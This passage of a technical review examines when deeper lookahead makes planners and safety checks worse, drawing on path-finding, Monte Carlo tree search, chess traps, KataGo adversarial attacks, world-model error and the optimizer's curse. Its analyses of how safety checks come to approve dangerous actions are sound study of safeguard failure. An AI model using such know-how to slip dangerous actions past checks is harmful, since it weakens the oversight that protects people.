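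In *Evolving Real-Time Heuristics Search Algorithms with Building Blocks*, Chowdhury and Silva (2018) used simulated evolution to combine parts of published path-finding methods. Among the best combinations, those that searched deeper likewise found paths closer to the shortest. But evolution had selected combinations whose parts worked well together, so the result does not show that adding depth would improve an ordinary program.

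The best depth also varied from place to place. In the 2006 study, choosing the best depth for each problem would have reduced the average path length to 107.9, which is 38.5 percent less than at depth 1, but this requires knowing the results at all ten depths in advance. On one map, Luštrek and Bulitko calculated the best depth for every starting square and let the program switch depth as the character moved. The average path was 113.3 units long, compared with 253.2 at the best fixed depth. Storing one depth for each group of neighbouring squares required much less preparation and kept much of the benefit. A safety check that uses the same horizon in every situation may have the same weakness, but to fix it a designer would first need to know which situations call for which depth.

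### Optimistic and pessimistic evaluations

Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should be optimistic or pessimistic. In path-finding, an optimistic evaluation underestimates the remaining distance and a pessimistic one overestimates it. Similarly, an optimistic safety check underestimates danger and a pessimistic one overestimates it.

The studies measured different things:

| Study | Setting | Measure | Result |
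|---|---|---|---|
| Luštrek | Random two-level trees | Share of trees where depth 2 does worse than depth 1 | Consistency helped most; optimism helped only in some cases |
| Piltaver and colleagues | 8-puzzle | Error rate at depth 5 compared with depth 1 | Pessimistic best, optimistic worst |
| Luštrek and Bulitko | Game maps | Share of problems where any added step of depth lengthens the path | 92.8% with optimistic, 86.2% with pessimistic |
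| Tavčar | Mazes | Error rate for the first move at depth 5 compared with depth 1 | Pessimistic best, optimistic worst |

Later papers make the disagreement look sharper than it was. Luštrek and Bulitko cite the random trees as evidence that consistent and admissible (optimistic) evaluations prevent pathology, while Zuckerman and colleagues cite them as evidence for pessimistic ones. In the original experiment, optimism made a difference only when the evaluation was also consistent and its errors followed a distribution based on the normal curve.

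On the game maps, the two measures of success gave conflicting results. Fewer problems showed any pathology with the pessimistic evaluation, but 54.8 percent had at least four increases in path length, compared with 18 percent with the ordinary evaluation. The paths were still nearly optimal, and 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter than with the ordinary evaluation. Counting increases treats a detour of one square the same as a detour of hundreds, so it is a poor measure of how well the program performs.

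Luštrek and Bulitko explain why pessimistic estimates, which overstate the cost, should help. A search for the lowest cost favours states with low estimates. If every estimate is too low, the lowest is likely to be one of the most inaccurate, and a deeper search has more estimates to choose from. With pessimistic estimates, the lowest is likely to be one of the most accurate, so comparing more of them improves the result.

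The earlier threshold check, with a limit of 50 and a true danger score of 60 for the action Go, shows how large the effect can be. The balanced evaluation is the original one, with random errors in both directions. The optimistic evaluation always subtracts the size of the error, and the pessimistic one always adds it. The last column is for a safe action with a true score of 45.

| States evaluated per action | Approves Go, optimistic | Approves Go, balanced | Approves Go, pessimistic | Blocks the safe action, pessimistic |
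|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 15.9% | 0% | 61.7% |
| 2 | 53.4% | 29.2% | 0% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 49.9% | 0% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 95.3% | 74.9% | 0% | 2.1% |

With the pessimistic evaluation, extra states reduce false alarms and never cause a false-safe error. Similarly, the terminal constraint in control may reject a safe state but, with an accurate model, never accepts a trap state.

An evaluation that is pessimistic only on average does not give this protection, because a deeper search can still find the occasional state whose danger the evaluation underestimates. Luštrek and Bulitko made their evaluation pessimistic everywhere by using the true distances, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Pessimism also does more harm when the environment moves between the agent's actions. If the check assumes the worst response, it uses the highest danger score at those steps, which may be the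 most exaggerated one.

### Mistakes the agent can undo

The path-finding and puzzle results are about mistakes that an agent can reverse. A character that takes a wrong turn can walk back, and a player can slide a tile back. Bulitko and Lee's method requires every action to have a reverse action, so their problems contain no trap states, and the worst result of a bad choice is a longer journey. The increase from 175 to 226 units in the 2006 study shows that a deeper search can make an agent waste more time, but not that it makes catastrophe more likely.

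Trap states might change the results in either direction. When only the agent moves, all the states after a trap state have the same true safety value. This is the highest possible local similarity, and high local similarity gave the best protection against pathology in the experiments. But the doomed action in the earlier example has this property too, and deeper search still made the ranking check choose it far more often. Similar true values are not enough to prevent pathology if the evaluation is coarse and makes new errors at every state.

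Chess endgames would allow a more direct test, because a move can irreversibly turn a win into a draw or a loss, and databases give the correct result of every position. Researchers could count how often a search makes such a move at each depth, separately from moves that only delay the win. That count would be more useful for a safety check than the overall share of correct moves or the average path length.

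## Experiments with Monte Carlo tree search

The searches described so far mostly follow every branch to the same depth. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one state at a time and follows promising lines much further than others, so a designer sets a number of iterations instead of a depth. It first became prominent in Go, where each position has too many moves for minimax to search deeply. Modern systems may combine it with learned evaluations, as *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) notes. More iterations generally produce a deeper tree, so extra search could cause the same trouble as it does with minimax.

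### How UCT decides where to search

The most widely used version is UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees. Each iteration starts at the current state and works down the tree. At each state on the way, the search selects the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln n / n(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of the action so far, n is the number of visits to the state, and n(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there. On the opponent's turn, the search uses the mirror image of this rule and picks the action that looks worst for the agent.

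When the search reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds the state and estimates its value. The estimate can come from a handwritten formula, a neural network, or a playout, in which the program plays random moves to the end of the game. The search then includes this value in the average of every state it passed through. After the last iteration, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

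The exploration constant c determines how often the search returns to actions that look worse. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives √2 as the typical value for results between 0 and 1. Suppose a state has had 100 visits, 80 to an action with an average result of 0.6 and 20 to one with an average of 0.5. If c is √2, the two actions score 0.94 and 1.18, so the search tries the second one next. If c is 0.1, they score 0.62 and 0.55, so it stays with the first.

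UCT backs up averages. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) showed that this can make early mistakes slow to correct. Suppose an action has an average of 0.9 after 1,000 visits, and the search then finds a reply that always leads to harm. Minimax would lower the score to 0 at once, but even if every later UCT visit follows that reply and returns 0, the average is still 0.5 after 800 of those visits and 0.1 after 8,000.

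Averaging helps when individual evaluations are very noisy. Ramanujan and colleagues removed all chess knowledge from both methods, so minimax had to evaluate each unfinished position with a single random playout. When both methods could examine roughly the same number of positions, UCT scored 74 percent against minimax at depth 2, 94 percent at depth 4 and 96 percent at depth 6, counting draws as half. Depth still helped minimax in these tests, with the depth-6 version scoring 66 percent against the depth-2 version.

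Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT finds the best action if it runs long enough, but Coquelin and Munos showed a year later that the time required can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Even with this guarantee, a search could get worse for a long time before it gets better.

### Games with few safe moves

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested whether deeper lookahead can make Monte Carlo tree search choose worse moves. They invented critical win-loss games, a family of two-player games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move leads to another losing position. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win. Each of the other moves loses the win with probability γ, the critical rate, and otherwise keeps it.

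When γ is 0, a winning player can make any move and keep the win, but when γ is 1, every move except one gives the win to the opponent. The same rate applies to both players, so neither has an advantage. The program has the true value of each position as soon as it creates it, and it creates only the positions that the search visits. These games can therefore be much larger than Pearl's game, which requires a program to keep the whole tree in memory.

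They based the evaluations on real chess ratings. They took about 100,000 positions from random play and about 100,000 from strong play, and recorded how the chess program Stockfish rated each one without searching. They then used a deep Stockfish search to decide which positions were wins. Whenever UCT evaluated a position in a synthetic game, it received a rating drawn at random from the chess positions with the same true value, win or loss.

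The main experiment used games 50 moves long and covered 60 combinations of critical rate, number of moves per position, evaluation and exploration constant. For each combination, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games and ran UCT with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. They divided decision accuracy at each budget by accuracy at 10 iterations, so a ratio below 1 means the extra search made decisions worse.

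The critical rate mattered most:

| Critical rate γ | Effect of more search |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lower accuracy in every setting of the main experiment |
| 0.9 | Lower accuracy mainly with many moves per position and a high exploration constant |
| 0.5 | Almost no decline in any setting |

The decline at a γ of 1 also appeared in games 200 and 2,000 moves long. With minor exceptions, it persisted when the evaluations came from a program for the board game Othello.

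Minimax also got worse with depth in these games, particularly when γ was 0.7 or higher. High critical rates mean low local similarity, so this agrees with the earlier findings of Nau and colleagues. But they also linked pathology to evaluations with few distinct values, and the Stockfish ratings have many. Having many distinct values therefore does not prevent pathology if the evaluation often gives winning and losing positions similar ratings.

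### Going wrong with perfect evaluations

Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that UCT can get worse with more search even if every evaluation is correct. Their theorem applies when γ is 1 and the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of iterations.

The first step of the proof shows that such a large constant overrides the averages, so the search always visits whichever action it has tried less often. It therefore fills the tree level by level and spends as much time on terrible moves as on good ones.

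The second step compares the share of winning positions after a good action and after a bad one. Let b be the number of moves per position, and let k be the expected share of a winning player's moves that keep the win:

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

If f is the share of positions at one level that the agent is winning, the share at the next level is kf after the agent's turn and kf + 1 − k after the opponent's. Starting from a position where the agent is winning and has the move, the share after 2d moves is therefore

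(1 + k^(2d+1)) / (1 + k)

As d grows, this approaches 1/(1 + k), whatever the value of the starting position. Each move multiplies the difference between the good branch and the bad one by k, so after m moves the difference is k^m. With two moves per position and a γ of 1, k is ½, which gives these numbers:

| Moves after the action | Positions in each branch | Won positions, good branch | Won positions, bad branch | Difference in share |
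|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 64 | 22 | 21 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 256 | 86 | 85 | 0.4% |

With ten moves per position, the difference is only 1 percent after two moves and 0.01 percent after four. With two moves per position and a γ of 0.5, it is still 32 percent after four moves, which helps explain why the decline almost disappeared at that rate.

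When γ is 1, the good branch has exactly one more won position at each level, so a search with perfect evaluations would still choose correctly if it stopped at the end of a level. But a search usually stops partway through a level, and chance differences in which positions it has visited can easily outweigh such a small lead. The following estimate, which is not in the paper, assumes two moves per position and a search that stops when it has visited one randomly chosen move from each position at the previous level.

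| Level where the search stops | Approximate iterations | Chance of choosing the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 770 | 10% |
| 12 | 12,300 | 32% |
| 16 | 197,000 | 44% |

Evaluating each action once, without further search, would always give the right answer here, and so would minimax at any depth. The error comes entirely from averaging over positions that competent players would never reach.

The theorem requires very large exploration constants, about 330 for 100 iterations and 233,000 for 10,000, but in the experiments accuracy fell at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan also ran UCT with perfect evaluations in games a billion moves long, and more search still lowered accuracy when exploration was high. Coquelin and Munos had suggested more exploration as a remedy for UCT's slow convergence, but these results show that it can also cause accuracy to fall with more search.

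Averaging can stop a safety check from approving doomed actions but make it block safe ones. Averages would have worked well in the earlier example, because 95 percent of the labels after each action were correct. But suppose that after the safe action, only one of the agent's two options at each step keeps it safe. Five steps later, 1 of 32 states is safe. With 5 percent of the labels wrong, 7.8 percent of the states after the safe action look safe, compared with 5 percent after the doomed one. A check that requires most states to look safe would block both actions, whereas a check that takes the maximum would usually approve both.

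### How similar real games are

Nguyen and Ramanujan measured critical rates in chess to find out whether high rates occur in practice. They sampled about 20,000 positions for each combination of game stage and style of play, and used Stockfish to search each position 20 half-moves deep. They counted how many of the other moves changed which side was ahead. In about 40 to 50 percent of positions, the critical rate was above 0.9. By 36 half-moves into the game, most positions had a rate below 0.1 or above 0.9.

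These figures probably overstate how often a chess move loses. The measure ignores draws, so a move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts the same as one that allows checkmate.

High critical rates also can't be enough to cause pathology. Minimax got worse with depth in the synthetic games when γ was high, but matches between versions of Belle and Fritz show that deeper search improves it in chess. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the synthetic evaluation's errors are independent and that the synthetic games have almost no early endings that the search can reach.

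Nguyen and Ramanujan found hardly any sign of the effect when they ran UCT on Pearl's game, where minimax does badly. Accuracy stayed roughly constant or improved with more search. They suggest that UCT becomes pathological only in large games with a more intricate structure, and they leave open whether this happens outside synthetic games. They recommend that users plot accuracy against search budget for their own application before relying on UCT. For a safety check, the plot would need to show the false-safe rate separately.

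### Traps that sampling misses

Some traps in real games are hard for UCT to find even though they are only a few moves away. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studies these "shallow traps" in chess. A player falls into a level-5 trap, for example, by making a move after which the opponent can force a win within five half-moves. The harm in such a trap state is near, but it depends on the opponent making the right replies.

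Such traps are fairly common in chess. The researchers examined 200 grandmaster games at four points each. At 47 half-moves in, about 12 percent of the positions offered at least one move into a trap of level 5 or lower. Sudden losses of this kind are very unlikely in Go, where players win by controlling territory.

A minimax search one half-move deeper than the trap's level is certain to find it. Ramanujan and colleagues let UCT examine as many positions as such a search would and compared its scores for the best move and the trap move. Scores range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so the trap move should score −1. They reported these scores for four boards:

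| Level of the trap | UCT's score for its preferred move | UCT's score for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move below its top-ranked move on all four boards, so a ranking check would have avoided the trap each time, although on two boards the scores differed by 0.01 or less. A threshold check that blocked only moves scoring below −0.5 would have allowed all four trap moves.

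More search did not reliably enable UCT to find the deeper traps. The researchers started UCT inside the trap, so that every iteration passed through it, and let UCT search up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. The score of the level-3 trap quickly approached −1. The scores of the level-5 and level-7 traps generally stayed above −0.15, although UCT did find the level-7 trap in some runs.

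UCT missed these traps partly because it searched too deeply. It spent nearly 70 percent of its time beyond level 5 when the trap was at level 5, and nearly 95 percent beyond level 7 when the trap was at level 7. Random playouts offer little help because they rarely contain the right sequence of replies. If the opponent needs three particular moves and has 30 to choose from each time, a random playout has a 1 in 27,000 chance of containing all three.

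A better evaluation did not make UCT competitive in chess. In their other paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the playouts with the evaluation from GNU Chess. This made UCT much stronger, but even with 50,000 iterations it played only about as well as a minimax search of two half-moves with the same evaluation. They also compared minimax searches of two and eight half-moves to find positions where a wrong move loses a significant advantage, though not necessarily the game. They found at least one such position in 26 of 50 grandmaster games.

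UCT has less trouble in other games. Both it and minimax do well in Mancala, according to *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that in the board game Breakthrough, playouts that favour decisive moves and good captures seem to deal with traps. Even random playouts can be enough if the program uses MCTS-Solver, an addition that records proven wins and losses exactly instead of averaging them. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes another remedy, which is to add shallow minimax searches at various stages of the process. A safety check could combine the two methods in the same way, using a complete search for nearby harm and sampling for anything further ahead.

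In the trap experiments, UCT's scores for the deeper traps stayed too high but did not get worse, so the experiments do not show pathology. But failing to detect a disaster five half-moves away, even with ten times the computation, is a serious weakness in a check that has to stop dangerous actions.

### Added search in strong Go programs

KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to exploit its mistakes. Without search, KataGo lost every game to this opponent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions that had trained against such attacks, using new opponents. The search budget is the number of visits, or iterations, per move:

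| Version of KataGo | Lower budget | Games lost | Higher budget | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own, first opponent | 4,096 | 59% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Tseng and colleagues' own, second opponent | 512 | 81% | 4,096 | 4% |

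Unlike in the Fritz matches, the opponent's search stayed at 600 visits per move, so the change within each row measures how much KataGo's extra search helped. More search reduced KataGo's losses in every row, but by very different amounts. An eightfold increase almost eliminated losses to one opponent, while the May 2024 version still lost more than half its games to another after a sixteenfold increase.

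The benefit of more search is less certain at very high visit counts. The 2022 version lost 41 of 50 games with a million visits per move and 36 of 50 with ten million, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

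## Experiments with learned models and learned values

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so only its evaluations can be wrong. A robot has no exact rules for its environment, so its planner often simulates with a learned world model. At the end of each simulation, the planner uses a learned value to estimate all the reward or danger still to come. Deeper planning can go wrong here because the model's errors compound and because the planner tends to pick plans whose value it has overestimated.

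### How prediction errors compound

A world model usually predicts one step at a time, and each prediction becomes the input to the next. Suppose every step adds a new error of size δ and multiplies the existing error by L. After H steps the total error is

δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

If L is 1, this comes to 5δ after 5 steps and 20δ after 20. If L is 1.2, as in a system where small differences grow, it comes to 7.4δ after 5 steps and 187δ after 20. If L is 0.8, it comes to 3.4δ after 5 steps and never exceeds 5δ.

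Real models differ just as widely in how fast their errors grow. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four and found that MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially, while the others' errors grew much less. *HaM-World* (2026) introduces a model for simulated robots and compares it with an established one, TD-MPC2. When a robot finger had to spin an object, HaM-World was much more accurate at 3 steps, with a squared error of 0.72 against TD-MPC2's 3.48, but about three times worse at 20 steps, with 11.55 against 3.90.

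An error that stays flat is not always a good sign. *SmallWorlds* suggests that some models gradually lose information about where the simulation started and predict from general patterns instead. Similarly, *HaM-World* describes how simulated states can converge until the model no longer distinguishes them. If this happened to a trap state and a safe one, a safety check would give both the same score.

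Prediction errors can also compound slowly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured one model's prediction error against real video and compared it with the error from assuming that nothing moves. The model's error was 6.6 percent of the baseline error after one planning step and 18.9 percent after fifteen, with no sudden collapse in accuracy.

A model's average error can obscure the errors that affect decisions. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added noise to the model's predictions of either relevant facts, such as the key's position, or irrelevant ones, such as the position of a distracting object. Two models had total errors within 1 percent of each other, but a planner looking four steps ahead succeeded 97 percent of the time with one and 37 percent with the other.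 Deeper simulation amplified the errors in relevant facts. Small errors did no harm because the planner rounded each position to the nearest square, but success fell sharply once repeated noise moved the agent or key into the wrong square.

Wang and colleagues also found that learned models were systematically wrong about rare events that decided the outcome but barely affected the average error.

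One-step accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for deep planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better for nearby goals, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions when the goals were distant. A larger step budget weakened this last result.

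### The optimizer's curse

Even without compounding, a planner that compares many plans will tend to overrate the one it picks. Suppose n plans are equally good, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is too high by roughly

σ√(2 ln n)

This formula overstates the effect somewhat, and subtracting σ/2 brings it closer to the true figure:

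| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner | √(2 ln n) | √(2 ln n) − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ | 0.98σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 1.65σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ | 2.53σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ | 3.22σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 5.26σ | 4.76σ |

An agent with four actions per step has more than a million possible ten-step plans. If the errors in the plans' estimated values were independent, the agent would overrate the plan that looked best by nearly five standard deviations.

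Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the options are not equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

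The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good, which is when the choice matters least, and it shrinks as their true values move apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some faulty figures from the original paper. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.54σ on average, and the choice is right 73 percent of the time. With two standard deviations between them, the overestimate falls to 0.21σ and the choice is right 92 percent of the time.

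The optimizer's curse is weaker when estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75 percent of the time. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time, so the average overestimate is zero.

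*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the standard remedy, which is to combine each estimate with what the planner expected beforehand. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors in the estimates, the planner should move every estimate halfway to the average. This removes the curse if the assumed amounts of variation are correct, but Ben-Haim asks where a planner would get those amounts.

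More search effort at a fixed depth can have the same effect. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tested a planner that steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze by repeatedly adjusting its plan to improve its predicted score. The researchers executed the plans after 0, 10, 30 and 90 adjustments in 720 situations. The extra adjustments mainly improved the predicted score rather than the actual result.

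### When the overestimates cancel and when they don't

In the earlier Stay and Go example, the overestimates cancelled out in the ranking because both actions had equally many continuations and equally noisy estimates. The overestimate is larger for an action with more continuations. With 64 continuations and a standard deviation of 10 points, it averages 23.4 points. That is enough to make a dangerous action look safer than a harmless one that has a single continuation and a true danger score 20 points lower.

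Unfamiliar actions cause a similar problem, because a learned value is usually less accurate in states that rarely appeared in training. In the following calculation, a safe action has a true danger score of 40 and a dangerous one has 60. Both have the same number of continuations, and the check scores each action by the lowest estimate among them. The estimates have a standard deviation of 5 for the safe action, which is familiar, and 15 for the dangerous one, which is not. The last column shows the results when both have a standard deviation of 15.

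| States evaluated per action | Average score, safe action | Average score, dangerous action | Ranking check chooses the dangerous action | Same, if both are equally noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 34.9 | 44.6 | 19% | 9% |
| 16 | 31.2 | 33.5 | 37% | 4% |
| 64 | 28.3 | 24.8 | 67% | 2% |

More search makes the ranking check safer when the noise is equal, but more dangerous when the noise is unequal, even though the estimates for the safe action have become three times more precise. With two options per step, a search six steps beyond the action reaches 64 states.

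### Tree search on trained Atari agents

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found this problem in Atari games. They added a tree search to agents that already played at a superhuman level. The search used an exact copy of each game, so it made no prediction errors, and it evaluated the furthest states it reached with the value estimates the agent had learned in training.

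The search often lowered the agents' scores, in some cases to the level of random play. In one example from Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the ball was falling and the agent had to move left to hit it. The agent's value estimates for the current state correctly favoured moving left, but when it searched one step ahead, it chose to move right. The trained agent almost always moved left in such situations, so it had seldom seen the states that follow other moves, and it overestimated their value.

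Other measurements fit this explanation. In Breakout, the average value error was 1.5 times lower for the agent's usual action than for other actions, and in the game Frostbite it was half as large. A one-step search chose the same action as the agent in only 18 percent of states in Breakout and 2 percent in Frostbite. Frostbite also had the largest drop in score. Its 18 actions give the search many chances to find an overestimate.

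Hallak and colleagues corrected this by subtracting a penalty from every action except the agent's usual one:

γ^d [√(2 ln A) (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2]

d is the search depth, A is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. The typical value error is σₒ after the usual action and σₑ after the others. The program estimates both from how much an action's value changes when the search goes one step deeper. The penalty is the difference between two optimizer's curses, one for each group of continuations.

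With this correction, scores improved with each added step up to depth 4, where they were often more than double the original agent's. In BeamRider they were about five times as high. In Asteroids the uncorrected search worked just as well. The researchers also multiplied the penalty by a tuned constant, so the gains are not due to the formula alone.

The experiment clearly shows that search can be worse than no search, but the uncorrected search did worst at depth 1, while the formula suggests that deeper search should do worse. With four actions, σₒ at 1, σₑ at 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the unfair advantage of the unusual actions is 1.7 at depth 1, 2.2 at depth 2 and 3.0 at depth 4, and it keeps growing until about depth 50. The results probably differ from the formula because a deeper search collects a larger number of exact rewards from the game, which the analysis assumes don't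 help in choosing an action. A check for rare catastrophes may not have this help, because nothing visibly bad happens until the harm occurs.

The correction could also backfire in a safety check, because it favours whatever the agent usually does. If the usual action is dangerous, the correction penalises the safe alternatives.

Training the agent with search avoids the mismatch, because the agent then learns about the states that the search visits. After two days of training on the same hardware, an agent with a depth-4 search scored 17,929 in Asteroids, compared with 2,093 at depth 1. Scores rose with every increase in depth in three of the five games and fell once in each of the other two.

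### Balancing model error against value error

The Atari experiment used an exact simulator. When both the model and the value are learned, a longer simulation relies less on the value at the end but more on the model. Thomas and colleagues faced this tradeoff in their safety method, where a horizon of 10 steps worked slightly better than one of 5.

Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how much a planner with horizon H can lose compared with the best possible behaviour:

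2 [ αH · (γ − γ^H) / ((1 − γ^H)(1 − γ)) · Δc/2 + αH · γ^H / (1 − γ^H) · ΔV/2 + α / (1 − γ) + γ^H ε / (1 − γ^H) ]

Here α is the model's largest error per step, ε is the largest error in the learned value, and Δc and ΔV are the ranges of the cost per step and of the total cost. The term with ε shrinks as H grows, because the planner discounts the final value by γ^H. The terms with αH grow overall.

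Suppose γ is 0.9, costs per step lie between 0 and 1, α is 0.01 and ε is 2. The limit then works out as follows:

| Horizon | From value error | From model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 1.1 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The total is lowest at 19 steps. If the learned value were 20 times more accurate, the best horizon would fall to 6 steps, since looking further ahead before relying on that value would help less. If the model were 10 times more accurate instead, the best horizon would rise to 37 steps.

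These are worst-case limits, not predictions. No planner in this example can lose more than 10, so the limit of 37.1 is uninformative. Bhardwaj and colleagues also point out that designers rarely know α and ε, which they would need to calculate the best horizon. Their method instead takes a weighted average of the estimates from every horizon up to H.

A similar theorem does not even imply that an intermediate horizon is best. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, limit the loss to

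2/(1 − γ^H) · [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε]

where ε_p is the loss from failing to find the best plan under the model, and C is the model's contribution. Bhardwaj and colleagues count H steps of accumulated model error at every step of the plan, whereas Sikchi and colleagues count only t steps of error at step t. If the largest possible value equals the largest reward received forever, their model term works out to be the same at every horizon. Extra depth can then raise the limit only if longer plans are harder to optimise, which would increase ε_p. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) still uses this theorem for planners with learned models. The mathematics therefore shows clearly why depth protects against a bad value estimate, but the growth of model error with depth depends partly on how loosely one calculates it.

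### Planning horizon and amount of data

Before these theorems, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explained that shorter planning can help by reducing a form of overfitting. An overfitted model matches chance patterns in its training data and does badly on new cases. Similarly, a planner with little data can find a complicated plan that looks good only because of errors in its model.

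They varied the horizon through the planner's discount factor, γ, which gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0, the planner considers only the immediate reward, so errors in predicting the next state cannot affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

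Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 such worlds with random rewards and transitions. The true discount factor was always 0.99, but planners with little data did better using a lower one. As the planners' discount factor increased, their plans kept improving under the estimated model, but actual performance improved and then got worse. With more data, the best discount factor for planning was higher.

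Lowering γ makes the planner less sensitive to errors in its model, but also to delayed catastrophes, which is a serious drawback for a safety check. Harm 20 steps away counts for 82 percent of its full weight when γ is 0.99, but only 12 percent when γ is 0.9.

### Planning depth in recent world models

*HaM-World* contains a more direct test of depth. After training was complete, the researchers changed only the number of steps that the planner simulates. Higher returns are better:

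| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon and its return | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 steps, 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Run like a cheetah | 184.4 | 14 steps, 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 steps, 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 6 steps, 150.6 | 126.0 |

Extending the lookahead from 6 to 20 steps reduced return by 86 percent on the finger task and by 9 and 16 percent on two other tasks. Returns fell even though the planner carried out only the first action of each plan before planning again from a real observation.

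Compounding error cannot be the whole explanation. At 20 steps, the model's error was larger in the reaching task than in the finger task (14.05 compared with 11.55), but the loss of return was much smaller. The planner sampled the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, although good 20-step plans are harder to find than good 6-step ones. The model had also learned from data collected with a 6-step horizon. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to separate such causes. If a different planner with the same model and computing budget fails less often, the difference must come from the original planner's search, which can fail by finding a plan that the model scores too highly.

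Other recent work suggests that many planners do not look far enough ahead. The planner in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* simulated only 25 steps ahead, although its goals were 100 steps away and the model stayed fairly accurate for 75. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) cites a finding that plan rankings are reliable only when the goal lies within the simulated horizon, and reports the same result in its own tasks.

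An agent can look further ahead with fewer added errors by predicting in larger jumps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) used recordings of real robots to compare a model that takes small time steps with one that takes large ones. The small steps were more accurate up to about one second ahead, but beyond 1.5 seconds a single large step was more accurate than a chain of small ones. *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) trained a model to predict over varying lengths of time and raised success from 36 to 68 percent on a navigation task with goals 100 steps away. This comparison favors the new model, because the researchers reported the best of three planners for each setting. With large jumps, a check might also miss a brief collision that occurs between two predicted states, but neither paper tests this.

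Designers can also vary how far ahead an agent plans. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trained a system to estimate how much model error would accumulate around each state and to plan less far ahead where the model was poor. This made learning more efficient, but a safety check that did the same would look least far ahead in unfamiliar situations, where there may be the most to discover.

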